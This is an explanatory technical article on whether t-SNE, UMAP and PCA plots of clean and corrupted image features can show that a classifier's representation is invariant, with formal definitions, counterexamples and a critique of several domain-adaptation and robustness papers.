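# Embedding plots as evidence that a classifier's features are stable under perturbation

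## What the plots are and what they are used to prove

An embedding plot is a two-dimensional scatterplot of data that has far more than two dimensions. In research on image classifiers, each dot usually represents one image, and its position is derived from numbers the classifier computes before giving its answer. Researchers who want classifiers to work on noisy, blurred or maliciously altered images often draw these plots for both clean images and degraded copies. If the two sets of dots cover the same area, or if each class forms its own cluster, they tend to conclude that the classifier's internal representation is stable under the degradation.

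A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The list that a chosen layer outputs for an input is that input's feature vector, a point in a feature space with one axis per number. The chosen layer is usually the last one before the output, because only a linear classifier remains after it. This linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the largest sum. These sums divide the feature space into regions, one per class, so the position of a feature vector determines the prediction.

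### From images to dots

The inputs are usually test images that were not used in training. A common source is CIFAR-10, whose test set holds 10,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. For perturbed versions, the benchmark CIFAR-10-C supplies the same test images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. An adversarial attack instead computes a separate small change for each image to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Each version of the input set, clean or perturbed in a stated way at a stated severity, is one condition. Every perturbed image has a clean original, so the data come in clean-perturbed pairs.

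The researchers run all of these images through the trained network and record the feature vectors. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026), the network produces 512 numbers per image just before its linear classifier, and the test set, BloodMNIST, has 3,421 images. Eleven corruption types at five severities, plus the clean condition, make 56 conditions and 191,576 feature vectors.

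A dimensionality-reduction method then replaces each vector with two coordinates. The three methods most relevant here are t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. For one of its t-SNE figures, *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) takes the 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5, scales every feature vector to length one and measures Euclidean distances. It sets perplexity, which determines roughly how many neighbours each point has, to 30. Each panel of the figure is a separate t-SNE run.

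Colour is chosen last, and it determines what the plot can show. Colouring the dots by condition shows whether clean and perturbed images mix, while colouring them by class shows whether images of the same class stay grouped. Some plots show both condition and class. *Robust-GCD* (2026) uses colour for class, filled markers for clean images and hollow markers for corrupted ones. A reader still cannot tell which hollow marker belongs to which filled one, which would require a line joining each pair.

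### The chain from overlap to robustness

Plots of this kind are routine. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, call them standard for explaining what models have learned, and list about fifty examples. In work on robustness the plot carries a more particular argument; *Deep Edge Filter* (2025), for instance, presents t-SNE plots of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 features as visual confirmation of what its filter does to a network. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

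1. Clean and perturbed points overlap in the plot.
2. Therefore clean and perturbed feature vectors overlap in the feature space.
3. Therefore the representation is invariant to the perturbation.
4. Therefore the classifier is robust: its accuracy on perturbed inputs stays close to its accuracy on clean ones.

Each step in this argument needs its own support. Whether overlap in the plot reflects overlap in the feature space depends on the reduction method, because reducing 512 numbers to two discards information, which may include the effect of the perturbation. Whether overlap shows invariance depends on what "invariant" means, since two clouds of points can coincide even when every point has moved. Invariance implies robustness only if the classifier was accurate in the first place.

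A second version of the argument is that if the class clusters stay apart in the plot, they also stay apart in the feature space, so the classifier can still tell the classes apart. The last step can fail, because a cluster can contain a single class and still lie in the region that the linear classifier assigns to another class. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments in *HOLE* (2025), increasing corruption broke each class into many small clusters without merging the classes, and accuracy fell.

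### Four things that "invariant" can mean

Let $x$ be an input, $T(x)$ its perturbed copy, $\phi(x)$ the feature vector of $x$, and $h$ the part of the classifier that turns a feature vector into a label. $X$ and $Y$ stand for a randomly drawn input and its class, and $P$ for a probability distribution.

| Kind of invariance | Condition | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $\lVert \phi(T(x)) - \phi(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for nearly every $x$ | both members of each pair |
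| Distributional | $P(\phi(T(X))) = P(\phi(X))$ | one pool of vectors per condition |
| Class-conditional | $P(\phi(T(X)) \mid Y = c) = P(\phi(X) \mid Y = c)$ for every class $c$ | one pool per condition and class |
| Prediction | $h(\phi(T(x))) = h(\phi(x))$ for nearly every $x$ | both outputs for each pair |

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the pointwise condition has to be small, and it is sensible to compare it with the distance between the feature vectors of two different images of the same class. If an image's feature vector moves by much less than that distance, it can still be told apart from the vectors of other images in the class.

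If the features do not move, the other three properties follow. If they move by up to $\varepsilon$, prediction invariance also requires the clean feature vector to lie further than $\varepsilon$ from the nearest boundary between class regions. An adversarial attack is a search for inputs that fail this condition.

Class-conditional invariance implies distributional invariance, because the overall distribution is the average of the class distributions, weighted by class size, and the perturbation does not change class sizes. It also implies equal accuracy before and after the perturbation, because the probability that a cat's features fall in the cat region stays the same. It does not imply the same prediction for each image, since a classifier could misclassify a tenth of the cat images when they are sharp and a different tenth when they are blurred.

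A classifier's predictions can stay the same even when its features move a long way. A linear classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between its weighted sums, so a feature vector can move any distance in a direction that leaves those differences unchanged. A plot in which clean and perturbed points form two separate clouds therefore doesn't prove fragility either.

Researchers in causal inference have formally studied the gap between individuals and distributions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies stress tests, in which an analyst changes a part of the input that should not matter, such as "Mexican" to "Indian" in a sentence about tasty food, and checks whether the output changes. Let $Z$ be the irrelevant factor and $X(z)$ the input as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually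 invariant to $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$. When $Z$ is the condition, this is prediction invariance.

Veitch and colleagues use that definition to derive properties that an analyst can test on ordinary data. Depending on the causal structure behind the data, $f(X)$ must be independent of $Z$ either outright or within each class. For feature vectors instead of outputs, these conditions correspond to distributional and class-conditional invariance. Veitch and colleagues stress that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because they only constrain distributions, while the definition applies to individual inputs. They test distributions because ordinary data contain only one version of each input. A corruption benchmark contains both versions, so robustness researchers could compare them directly for each input, but a plot that pools the points loses this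 advantage.

A variable's distribution can stay the same even when its value changes for every input. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this with a very small model, in which a two-valued variable equals 0 for half of the inputs and the intervention always flips it. After the flip, the variable still equals 0 for half of the inputs, so its distribution is unchanged.

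Their more general calculation covers a two-valued feature that equals 0 with probability $p$ in both conditions. If $\lambda$ is the share of inputs for which the feature equals 0 both times, then the share whose value stays the same is $1 - 2p + 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 2p - 1)$ and $p$. For $p = 0.5$, the unchanged share can be anything from none to all. For $p = 0.9$, it lies between 80% and 100%, but only because a feature that is nearly always 0 in both conditions cannot change often. A feature that distinguishes two equally common classes has $p = 0.5$, so equal distributions give no assurance that its value stays the same for individual inputs.

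### A perturbation that swaps two classes

Applying the same flip to whole classes can make a classifier useless even though the overlap is perfect. Suppose a classifier separates equal numbers of cats and dogs using a single feature. Clean cats have values spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and clean dogs have values spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The classifier labels values below 0.5 "cat" and values above 0.5 "dog", so it is always right on clean data. A perturbation then adds 0.6 to every cat's value and subtracts 0.6 from every dog's.

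The perturbed cats now occupy the range from 0.6 to 1 and the perturbed dogs the range from 0 to 0.4. Each range still contains half of all values, spread evenly, so distributional invariance holds. Pointwise invariance fails for every input, because each one has moved by more than the width of its own class. Class-conditional invariance fails for both classes, and every prediction is wrong.

A plot coloured only by condition shows clean and perturbed points overlapping in two clusters. Colouring by class does not reveal the swap between cats and dogs if the two conditions are in separate panels, because each panel still shows a neat cluster of cats and a neat cluster of dogs. t-SNE can rotate or mirror its layout from one run to the next, so a cat cluster on the left in one panel and on the right in the other is not evidence of a swap. The swap is visible only when clean and perturbed points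 share one layout and the markers distinguish both class and condition.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a version of this example for a neighbouring problem. Domain adaptation means training a classifier on labelled data from one source and applying it to unlabelled data from another, called the target. Their source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Their target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. In this raw form the task is easy, since a single rule (label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5) gets everything right on both sides. They then apply a feature map that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of features become uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels now run in opposite directions. Whatever a classifier says about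 a given feature value, it is right on one side and wrong on the other, so

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = 1,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ is the error on the source data and $\varepsilon_T$ the error on the target data. A classifier with 2% error on the source has 98% error on the target. Better training on the source makes matters worse.

A well-known bound shows where the damage hides. Leaving aside a term for sample size, it reads

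$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \lambda^*,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two feature distributions are and $\lambda^*$ is the smallest total error that any single classifier of the permitted type can reach on both sides together. In the example $\lambda^*$ is 0 for the raw inputs and 1 for the features. Read with clean data as the source and perturbed data as the target, the bound sorts the evidence in a robustness paper. Clean accuracy gives $\varepsilon_S$, and an overlap plot is at best informal evidence about $d$. Neither has any bearing on $\lambda^*$, and without labels on the perturbed points nobody can estimate it.

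Two other papers from 2019 came to similar conclusions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a case in which matching the feature distributions produces a classifier worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source data would have generalised. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* gives two representations that satisfy the same training objective perfectly, one with no error on the target data and the other with the maximum error.

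An ordinary blur is unlikely to exchange cats and dogs so neatly, but a partial exchange is less far-fetched. Suppose the perturbation moves a share $q$ of the cats into the dog range and the same share of the dogs into the cat range, and leaves the rest where they were. Accuracy is then $1 - q$, but the overall distribution is the same for every value of $q$ from 0 to 1, so a plot coloured by condition looks the same at 95% accuracy as at 60%.

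A representation can also be stable because it has lost the information that the task needs. Zhao and colleagues mention a feature map that sends every input to the same constant. All four kinds of invariance then hold exactly under any perturbation, but the classifier can only give every input the same answer.

### How t-SNE places the points

The argument so far assumes overlap in the feature space. Whether overlap in the plot is evidence of this depends on the method used to map feature vectors to dots. The most common method in this literature is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It is designed to place points that are close in the feature space close together in the plot. Class labels affect only the colours of the dots, not their positions.

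Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the feature vectors. The algorithm first converts distances into affinities, which are weights for pairs of points as neighbours. The affinity of point $j$ from the standpoint of point $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\left(-\lVert z_i - z_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}, \qquad p_{i|i} = 0.$$

The numerator is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel centred on $z_i$, and the denominator makes the affinities of each point add up to 1. A near neighbour gets a large share of that total, and a distant point gets almost none.

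The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the affinity fades with distance, and every point has its own. The user does not set the bandwidths directly but chooses a perplexity, defined as

$$\text{perplexity of point } i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad \text{where} \quad H_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{j|i} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j|i}}.$$

Here $H_i$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the affinities of point $i$ are spread. If point $i$ had equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30, so perplexity can be read as an effective number of neighbours. Perplexity rises steadily with the bandwidth $\sigma_i$, so a binary search finds the bandwidth that gives each point the chosen perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range.

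The search produces narrow kernels in dense regions and wide ones in sparse regions. A point far from all the others still has a full unit of affinity, divided among its nearest neighbors. If every distance in the data grew tenfold, the bandwidths would grow with them and the affinities would stay the same. The plot therefore has no scale for measuring how far the features have moved.

The affinity of $j$ for $i$ need not equal that of $i$ for $j$, so the algorithm averages the two:

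$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

Averaging also handles outliers. With one common bandwidth, a point far from all others would have tiny affinities to all of them, so its position in the plot would hardly affect the objective being minimized. After averaging, each point's affinities sum to more than $1/(2n)$, so every point's position has some effect.

The dots need affinities too. Let $y_i$ be the position of point $i$ in the plot. Its affinity with $y_j$ uses a different kernel, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

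$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}, \qquad q_{ii} = 0.$$

The new kernel addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A plane has too little room for the neighbourhoods of a high-dimensional space. Eleven points can be equidistant from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a circle only quadruples its area. Points at a moderate distance in the feature space therefore have to go much further out in the plot if near neighbours are to be placed correctly. SNE, an earlier version of the method, used a Gaussian kernel in the plot as well as in the feature space. Under that kernel, each of these too-distant points exerts a weak pull towards the centre,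 and together these pulls crush the map into the middle and close the gaps between clusters.

The Student-t kernel has heavier tails than SNE's Gaussian, so it falls off much more slowly with distance. Before normalisation, a kernel value of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 under the Gaussian and almost 10 under the Student-t. For a value of 0.0001, the distances are about 3 and 100. The same modest affinity can thus correspond to a much wider gap in the plot, which removes the unwanted pull. This means the white space between clusters is partly a product of the kernel. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that data with arbitrarily weak cluster separation can produce a strongly clustered plot.

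The algorithm then looks for positions at which the two sets of affinities agree. Its measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

which is zero when they match exactly and positive otherwise. The measure is lopsided. A pair with $p_{ij} = 0.01$ and $q_{ij} = 0.001$, close neighbours that the plot has pulled apart, adds 0.023 to the cost (with natural logarithms). A pair with the values reversed, two distant points that the plot has put side by side, contributes −0.0023. It does harm only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ add up to 1 and this pair uses up a share that other pairs could have had. The objective thus punishes torn neighbourhoods heavily and false neighbours lightly. For the inference from overlap this is the less fortunate way round, since a false neighbour is just what would make a moved feature vector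 look as if it had stayed put.

Gradient descent does the minimising. It starts from random positions in a tiny cloud around the origin and repeatedly shifts each dot in the direction that lowers the cost. The gradient for dot $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2\right)^{-1}.$$

Each term acts like a spring between two dots. Where $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ the dots are too far apart and the spring pulls them together; where it falls short the spring pushes them away from each other. One iteration applies

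$$y_i^{(t)} = y_i^{(t-1)} - \eta \frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} + \alpha(t)\left(y_i^{(t-1)} - y_i^{(t-2)}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the last term, the momentum, carries part of the previous movement forward. (The pseudocode in the original paper has a plus sign before the gradient, which would climb the cost.) Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 iterations, with a momentum of 0.5 for the first 250 and 0.8 after that. Before any of this they used PCA to cut their data to 30 dimensions, which saves time and suppresses some noise.

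For the first 50 iterations they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, a technique called early exaggeration. The $q_{ij}$ still add up to 1, so they are too small to match the enlarged $p_{ij}$, and the optimisation concentrates on the largest affinities. This draws close neighbours into tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them. Whole clumps can then move past one another into a better overall arrangement before the affinities return to their true values.

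The t-SNE cost function has many local minima, so runs from different random starts may produce different layouts. Standard t-SNE also provides no formula for placing a new point in a finished plot. Showing clean and perturbed images in one plot therefore requires running the algorithm on both together, and the perturbed points then help determine where the clean ones go.

### UMAP and PCA

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), from McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, has a different theoretical starting point and ends in a similar computation. It first builds a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The link from $z_i$ to a neighbour $z_j$ at distance $d_{ij}$ has weight

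$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $z_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ takes whatever value makes the weights of point $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. Two one-way weights $a$ and $b$ between the same points merge into $a + b - ab$, the probability that at least one of two independent links exists.

The layout then pulls linked dots together in proportion to the weight of their link and pushes randomly sampled dots apart. These forces approximately minimise a cross-entropy, which penalises placing strongly linked dots far apart and weakly linked or unlinked dots close together. The starting positions are usually computed from the graph rather than chosen at random. The min-dist setting controls how tightly dots may pack, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic.

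UMAP, like t-SNE, is designed to preserve neighbourhoods and gives less importance to long distances, though McInnes and colleagues argue that it keeps more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does. Because UMAP subtracts $\rho_i$, the nearest neighbour of any point always gets the full weight of 1, however far away it is. A perturbed image whose features have drifted far from all the others therefore still has a link of maximal strength to some other point, and the layout pulls the two together.

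PCA (principal component analysis) is much older and simpler. It finds the direction in the feature space along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and uses the two as the axes of the plot. If the feature vectors are the rows of a matrix, and the mean of each column is subtracted, the resulting matrix has a singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^\top$. The first two columns of $V$ are the two directions, and the first two columns of $U\Sigma$ are the coordinates of the dots. The plot keeps a share $(s_1^2 + s_2^2) / \sum_k s_k^2$ of the variance, where $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, and authors can print this number beside the figure.

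PCA preserves as much of the data's spread as possible, but it shows curved or intricate structure poorly, and its plots of image features often look less tidy than those of t-SNE. Its output does have a definite meaning. Draganov and Dohn contrast it with UMAP, whose plots, they argue, permit few confident statements about the underlying data. PCA also gives a fixed formula for placing new points, so a researcher can compute the axes from clean images alone and add the perturbed ones afterwards without moving the clean ones.

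PCA projects points at right angles onto a plane, which can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Clean and perturbed points that are separated in a PCA plot are therefore at least as far apart in the feature space. Points that overlap in the plot, however, may still be far apart in the feature space. With 512 features, a perturbation can move every vector a long way along the 510 directions not plotted without changing the plot.

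## How published papers use the plots

The practice of treating overlap in embedding plots as evidence of invariance developed in domain adaptation. Robustness researchers draw similar plots, with clean images replacing the source data and corrupted images replacing the target data.

### Two domains, before and after adaptation

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) set out to train networks whose features are useful for classification and invariant to the change of domain, meaning that the features have the same or nearly the same distribution in each domain.

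Their network has three parts. A feature extractor computes the feature vector, a label predictor turns it into a class, and a domain classifier guesses from the same vector whether the image came from the source or the target. With weights $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the three parts, training looks for a balance point of

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = \sum_{i \in S} L_y^i(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda \sum_{i \in S \cup T} L_d^i(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

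Here $S$ and $T$ are the source and target images, $L_y^i$ is the classification loss on image $i$, $L_d^i$ is the domain classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two losses. Only source images have class labels, so only they enter the first sum. Training adjusts $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ to lower $E$, and $\theta_d$ to raise it. Because the domain loss is subtracted, the domain classifier gets better at telling the domains apart while the feature extractor changes the features to make that harder.

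A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier makes this possible with ordinary training software. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by $-\lambda$. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer paper by Ganin, Lempitsky and colleagues, sets $\lambda$ to $2/(1 + e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the share of training completed. $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Its small initial values keep the domain classifier's unreliable early signals from disturbing the features.

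The longer paper also contains the figure that later plots resemble. It shows t-SNE embeddings of activations from a network trained without adaptation and from one trained with it, with source images in blue and target images in red. The researchers conclude that adaptation brings the two feature distributions much closer. More generally, they see a "strong correspondence" between accuracy on the target domain and the overlap of the domains in such plots. They support this claim by pointing to the plots, without an overlap score or a correlation coefficient.

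One of the tasks the paper connects with the figure is nearly a corruption benchmark. The source data is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The target, MNIST-M, is made by laying each digit over a random patch of a colour photograph and taking the absolute difference of the pixel values. A person can still read the digits easily, but a network trained on plain MNIST does poorly. Every MNIST-M image starts from an MNIST digit, so a researcher could in principle compare each digit's features before and after the change, but the plot pools the points instead of pairing them.

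A smaller experiment in the same paper does follow individual inputs. Its data are two-dimensional, with crescent-shaped classes and a target domain that is a rotated version of the source. In the PCA plots of the features, the letters A to D mark four points from the tips of the crescents. Without adaptation, A and B nearly coincide although they belong to different classes, and so do C and D. With adaptation, the four points sit at opposite corners. The letters take up little space, and they would let a reader notice a class swap that would not be visible from the dots alone.

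The overlap in the main figure is good evidence that training roughly achieved its objective, but weaker evidence about accuracy. Ganin and Lempitsky note that matched distributions give equal accuracy under the covariate shift assumption, that a given feature vector has the same class probabilities in both domains. The cat-and-dog swap violates this assumption completely. They also note that using the domain classifier's loss to measure similarity requires the best domain classifier available. A weak one can fail to separate features that a stronger one would. To check for this on product reviews, the longer paper trains new linear classifiers on the features (the proxy A-distance).

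The longer paper compares its method with an older one, subspace alignment, which compresses the features to between 2 and 60 principal components before matching the domains. On the transfer from synthetic digits to photographs of house numbers, subspace alignment slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that the compression lost information, yet their t-SNE plots compress the features at least as far.

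### Does overlap go with accuracy?

*A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) directly tests the supposed correspondence. The researchers trained domain-adversarial networks with MNIST as the source and SVHN, photographed house numbers, as the target, attaching the domain classifier to each of the last eight layers in turn. For each network, they then trained a logistic regression to tell the domains apart from that layer's features. The regression's performance gives a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

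Two of the eight layers made training unstable. Among the other six, deeper layers generally allowed a better match between the domains without reducing source accuracy. The researchers conclude that low divergence together with high source accuracy does not imply better adaptation to the target. They attribute this to the greater capacity of a deeper feature extractor, which can match the distributions without putting target images of a "3" where the source images of a "3" are.

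This result comes from one pair of datasets, and a lower bound on divergence can be small when the true divergence is not, but it still counts against the correspondence between overlap and accuracy as a general rule. In the 2015 figure, the network trained with adaptation has more overlap and higher accuracy than the one trained without it. That comparison can't show whether, of two adapted networks, the one with more overlap will be more accurate.

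Two domains can also overlap in a plot while the classes are poorly separated. *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses t-SNE to compare three networks: one trained on source data only, one trained with the paper's own method, and one trained with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions using the averages of transformed features. With source data only, the target points scatter. With the discrepancy penalty, the two domains have similar distributions in the plot, but the classes are not visibly distinct. With the paper's own method, the domains overlap and the clusters are separate. The last two networks would have looked similar in a plot coloured only by domain.

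In the same paper, the researchers interpret their plots "only qualitatively" because t-SNE depends on random choices and on settings such as perplexity. Such caution is uncommon in this literature. They still infer from the plots that their method learns consistent features for both domains.

*Domain-Invariant Adversarial Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaption* (2018) is less cautious, stating that after adaptation the features of the two domains have merged and "cannot be distinguished about the domain". A person looking at the plot can't tell the domains apart, but the plot doesn't show whether a classifier with access to all the features could.

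Papers on data other than photographs have since used the plots in the same way. *Machine learning the gap between real and simulated nebulae* (2024) applies domain-adversarial training to clouds of ionised gas in nearby galaxies, with simulated nebulae as the source and observed ones as the target. Each nebula is a vector of five numbers, which are ratios between the strengths of emission lines in its spectrum. In a t-SNE plot of these raw vectors, observed nebulae of some types fall into gaps that the simulations do not cover. In the plot of the learned features, points from both domains lie within the same clusters. The researchers take this overlap as a sign that the method has reduced the shift between domains. With only five input dimensions, they could also have plotted the ratios against each other, which would have shown the gaps in coverage on a physical scale.

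### Four plots from robustness research

In robustness papers, the plot usually supports a new method. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats corruption as a domain shift. Batch normalisation, a step in many networks, subtracts a mean from each channel of features and divides by a standard deviation. At test time, the network uses values stored during training, which no longer fit when the images are noisy. Benz and colleagues replace them with values computed from 32 corrupted images, without retraining the network.

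In *Robust Object Classification Approach using Spherical Harmonics*, Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2020) classify three-dimensional shapes given as clouds of points. They count the points in the cells of seven concentric spheres and describe the counts with spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a line. Their network then filters the coefficients. They perturb each shape with outliers, which are stray points scattered evenly through the cube that contains it.

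Tsai, Mao and Yang (2023), in *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception*, keep the network fixed and replace the corrupted image $x$ with $x + \lambda\,\mathrm{conv}(x, k)$ before classification, where $k$ is a small filter (3 by 3 pixels for CIFAR-10-C). They have no labels at this stage, so they choose $k$ to minimise a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image have similar features and different images have dissimilar ones.

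*Deep Edge Filter* replaces the features $h$ of a layer inside the network with $h - \mathrm{LPF}(h)$, where LPF is a low-pass filter, by default a local average. The idea is that the smooth part of the features carries peculiarities of the dataset, such as lighting and texture, while the sharp part carries what the classifier needs.

| Work | Perturbation | Inputs in the plot | Features | Conclusion from the plot |
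|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 1,000 noisy images, before and after the correction | image features of a ResNet-56 | the corrected features are "more clustered" |
| Mukhaimar and colleagues | 50% outliers | a few of 40 shape classes, clean and perturbed in separate panels | 1,024 numbers from the convolution | the features are "almost not affected" |
| Tsai and colleagues | several corruption types, severity not stated | corrupted images, one panel per method | last-layer outputs, compared by predicted class | clearer class separation demonstrates robustness |
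| *Deep Edge Filter* | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | clean and corrupted images in separate figures | features of a convolutional network and a vision transformer | the filter gives "relatively clear boundaries" between classes |

These four figures show whether perturbed inputs still form groups, but not whether clean and perturbed features overlap, because none of them puts both sets of points into one layout. The domain adaptation plots do, as does *Robust-GCD* with its hollow and filled markers. Mukhaimar and colleagues infer from clear clusters that outliers hardly affect the features, which goes further than their plot can show, since every cluster can move and still be clear.

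The reported accuracy suggests a larger effect than the plot does. The network classifies 82% of clean shapes correctly and 74% of shapes with 50% outliers, so it loses about a tenth of its correct classifications. That is still a good result compared with the simpler classifier in the same figure, which falls from 78% to 50%. The plot shows only a few representative classes, and the additional errors may be mostly in the others.

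The gap is wider in the work of Tsai and colleagues. Their figure compares an unadapted network, an existing adaptation method called MEMO, and MEMO combined with their own filter. The combination, which they say "clearly discriminates" the classes, misclassifies 54.8% of images averaged over the fifteen corruptions and five severities of CIFAR-10-C, compared with 56.1% for MEMO alone and 58.2% for the unadapted network. The corruptions shown in the figure may be easier than average.

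A possible reason is that they compare the features with respect to predicted classes. t-SNE embeds the last layer's outputs, which also determine the predicted class, so points with the same predicted class will tend to lie together whether or not the prediction is right. If the points are also coloured by predicted class, a cat that the network classifies as a dog appears among the dogs in the same colour, whereas colouring by true class would show the mistake.

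In *Deep Edge Filter*, the filter makes class boundaries look clearer in the plots of corrupted images for both networks. It also raises accuracy on those images from 49.6% to 57.7% for the convolutional network and from 60.8% to 68.1% for the transformer. The plots reflect the size of the accuracy changes less well. The researchers find the visual improvement more pronounced for the transformer, but its accuracy gain is, if anything, slightly smaller. They see no distinct difference between the plots for clean images, although the filter lowers the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The accuracy table, rather than the plots, shows that the gains on corrupted images are unlikely to be luck, since they are about three times the standard deviation of the unfiltered networks' accuracy on those images across five training runs (about 2.5 points).

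### Which perturbation gets a plot

A robustness paper usually tests many perturbations and has room to plot one or two, so the choice matters. For a ResNet-20, a smaller relative of the network in their figure, Benz and colleagues list accuracies for twelve corruptions at severity 3. A selection shows the spread:

| Corruption | Before correction | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | +28.9 |
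| Shot noise | 46.3% | 63.7% | +17.4 |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | +0.1 |
| Snow | 76.7% | 70.4% | −6.3 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | −7.3 |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | −7.8 |

Gaussian noise, the corruption in the t-SNE plot, shows the largest gain of all twelve. Similar plots for brightness or JPEG compression might well have looked worse after the correction. Even for Gaussian noise, the corrected ResNet-20 stays far below the 87.6% that the same architecture reaches when trained on such noise. Benz and colleagues report all of this and claim only that the plot gives some insight into the improvement, but a reader who saw only the figure would get a more favorable impression. The paper also reports that the correction reduces robustness to adversarial attacks, which a plot of noisy images cannot show.

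Mukhaimar and colleagues likewise plot the mildest of three perturbations, outliers. Their network's accuracy is 82% on clean shapes, 74% with 50% outliers, 72% with 80% of the points missing, and 62% with strong positional noise. They may have plotted outliers because these are the main subject of their paper, but the phrase "almost not affected" holds at most for outliers.

### What accompanies the plots

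Benz and colleagues come closest to checking the features themselves. They feed clean and noisy images through a network and compute the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

between the two feature outputs, averaged over the batch. Similarity falls as the noise gets stronger, and the correction raises it at all five severities. This measurement uses the whole feature vector and shows a dose-response pattern that the t-SNE plot, with its single severity, cannot. It has limits of its own. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, and the network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whereas the t-SNE plot comes from a ResNet-56 in the experiments on small images. The plot and the measurement therefore do not check each other.

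Mukhaimar and colleagues also make a paired comparison, but for a single shape. They pass the clean shape and the same shape with outliers through the convolution, subtract one output from the other and plot a histogram of the differences. They do this for their own design and for a variant that converts the output back to positions on the sphere with an inverse Fourier transform. They conclude that their design produces less error, but the two histograms are hard to compare because one counts differences between harmonic coefficients and the other counts differences between grid values. The accuracy figures are more convincing evidence, since the variant's accuracy falls from 78% to 58% with outliers.

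Tsai and colleagues measure distances between distributions of images instead of features. At severity 1, their filter reduces the average sliced Wasserstein distance between clean and corrupted images from 7.19 to 6.49. (The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many lines and measures how far the points on each line must move to turn one set into the other.) The distance rises for seven of the fifteen corruptions, including brightness and JPEG compression.

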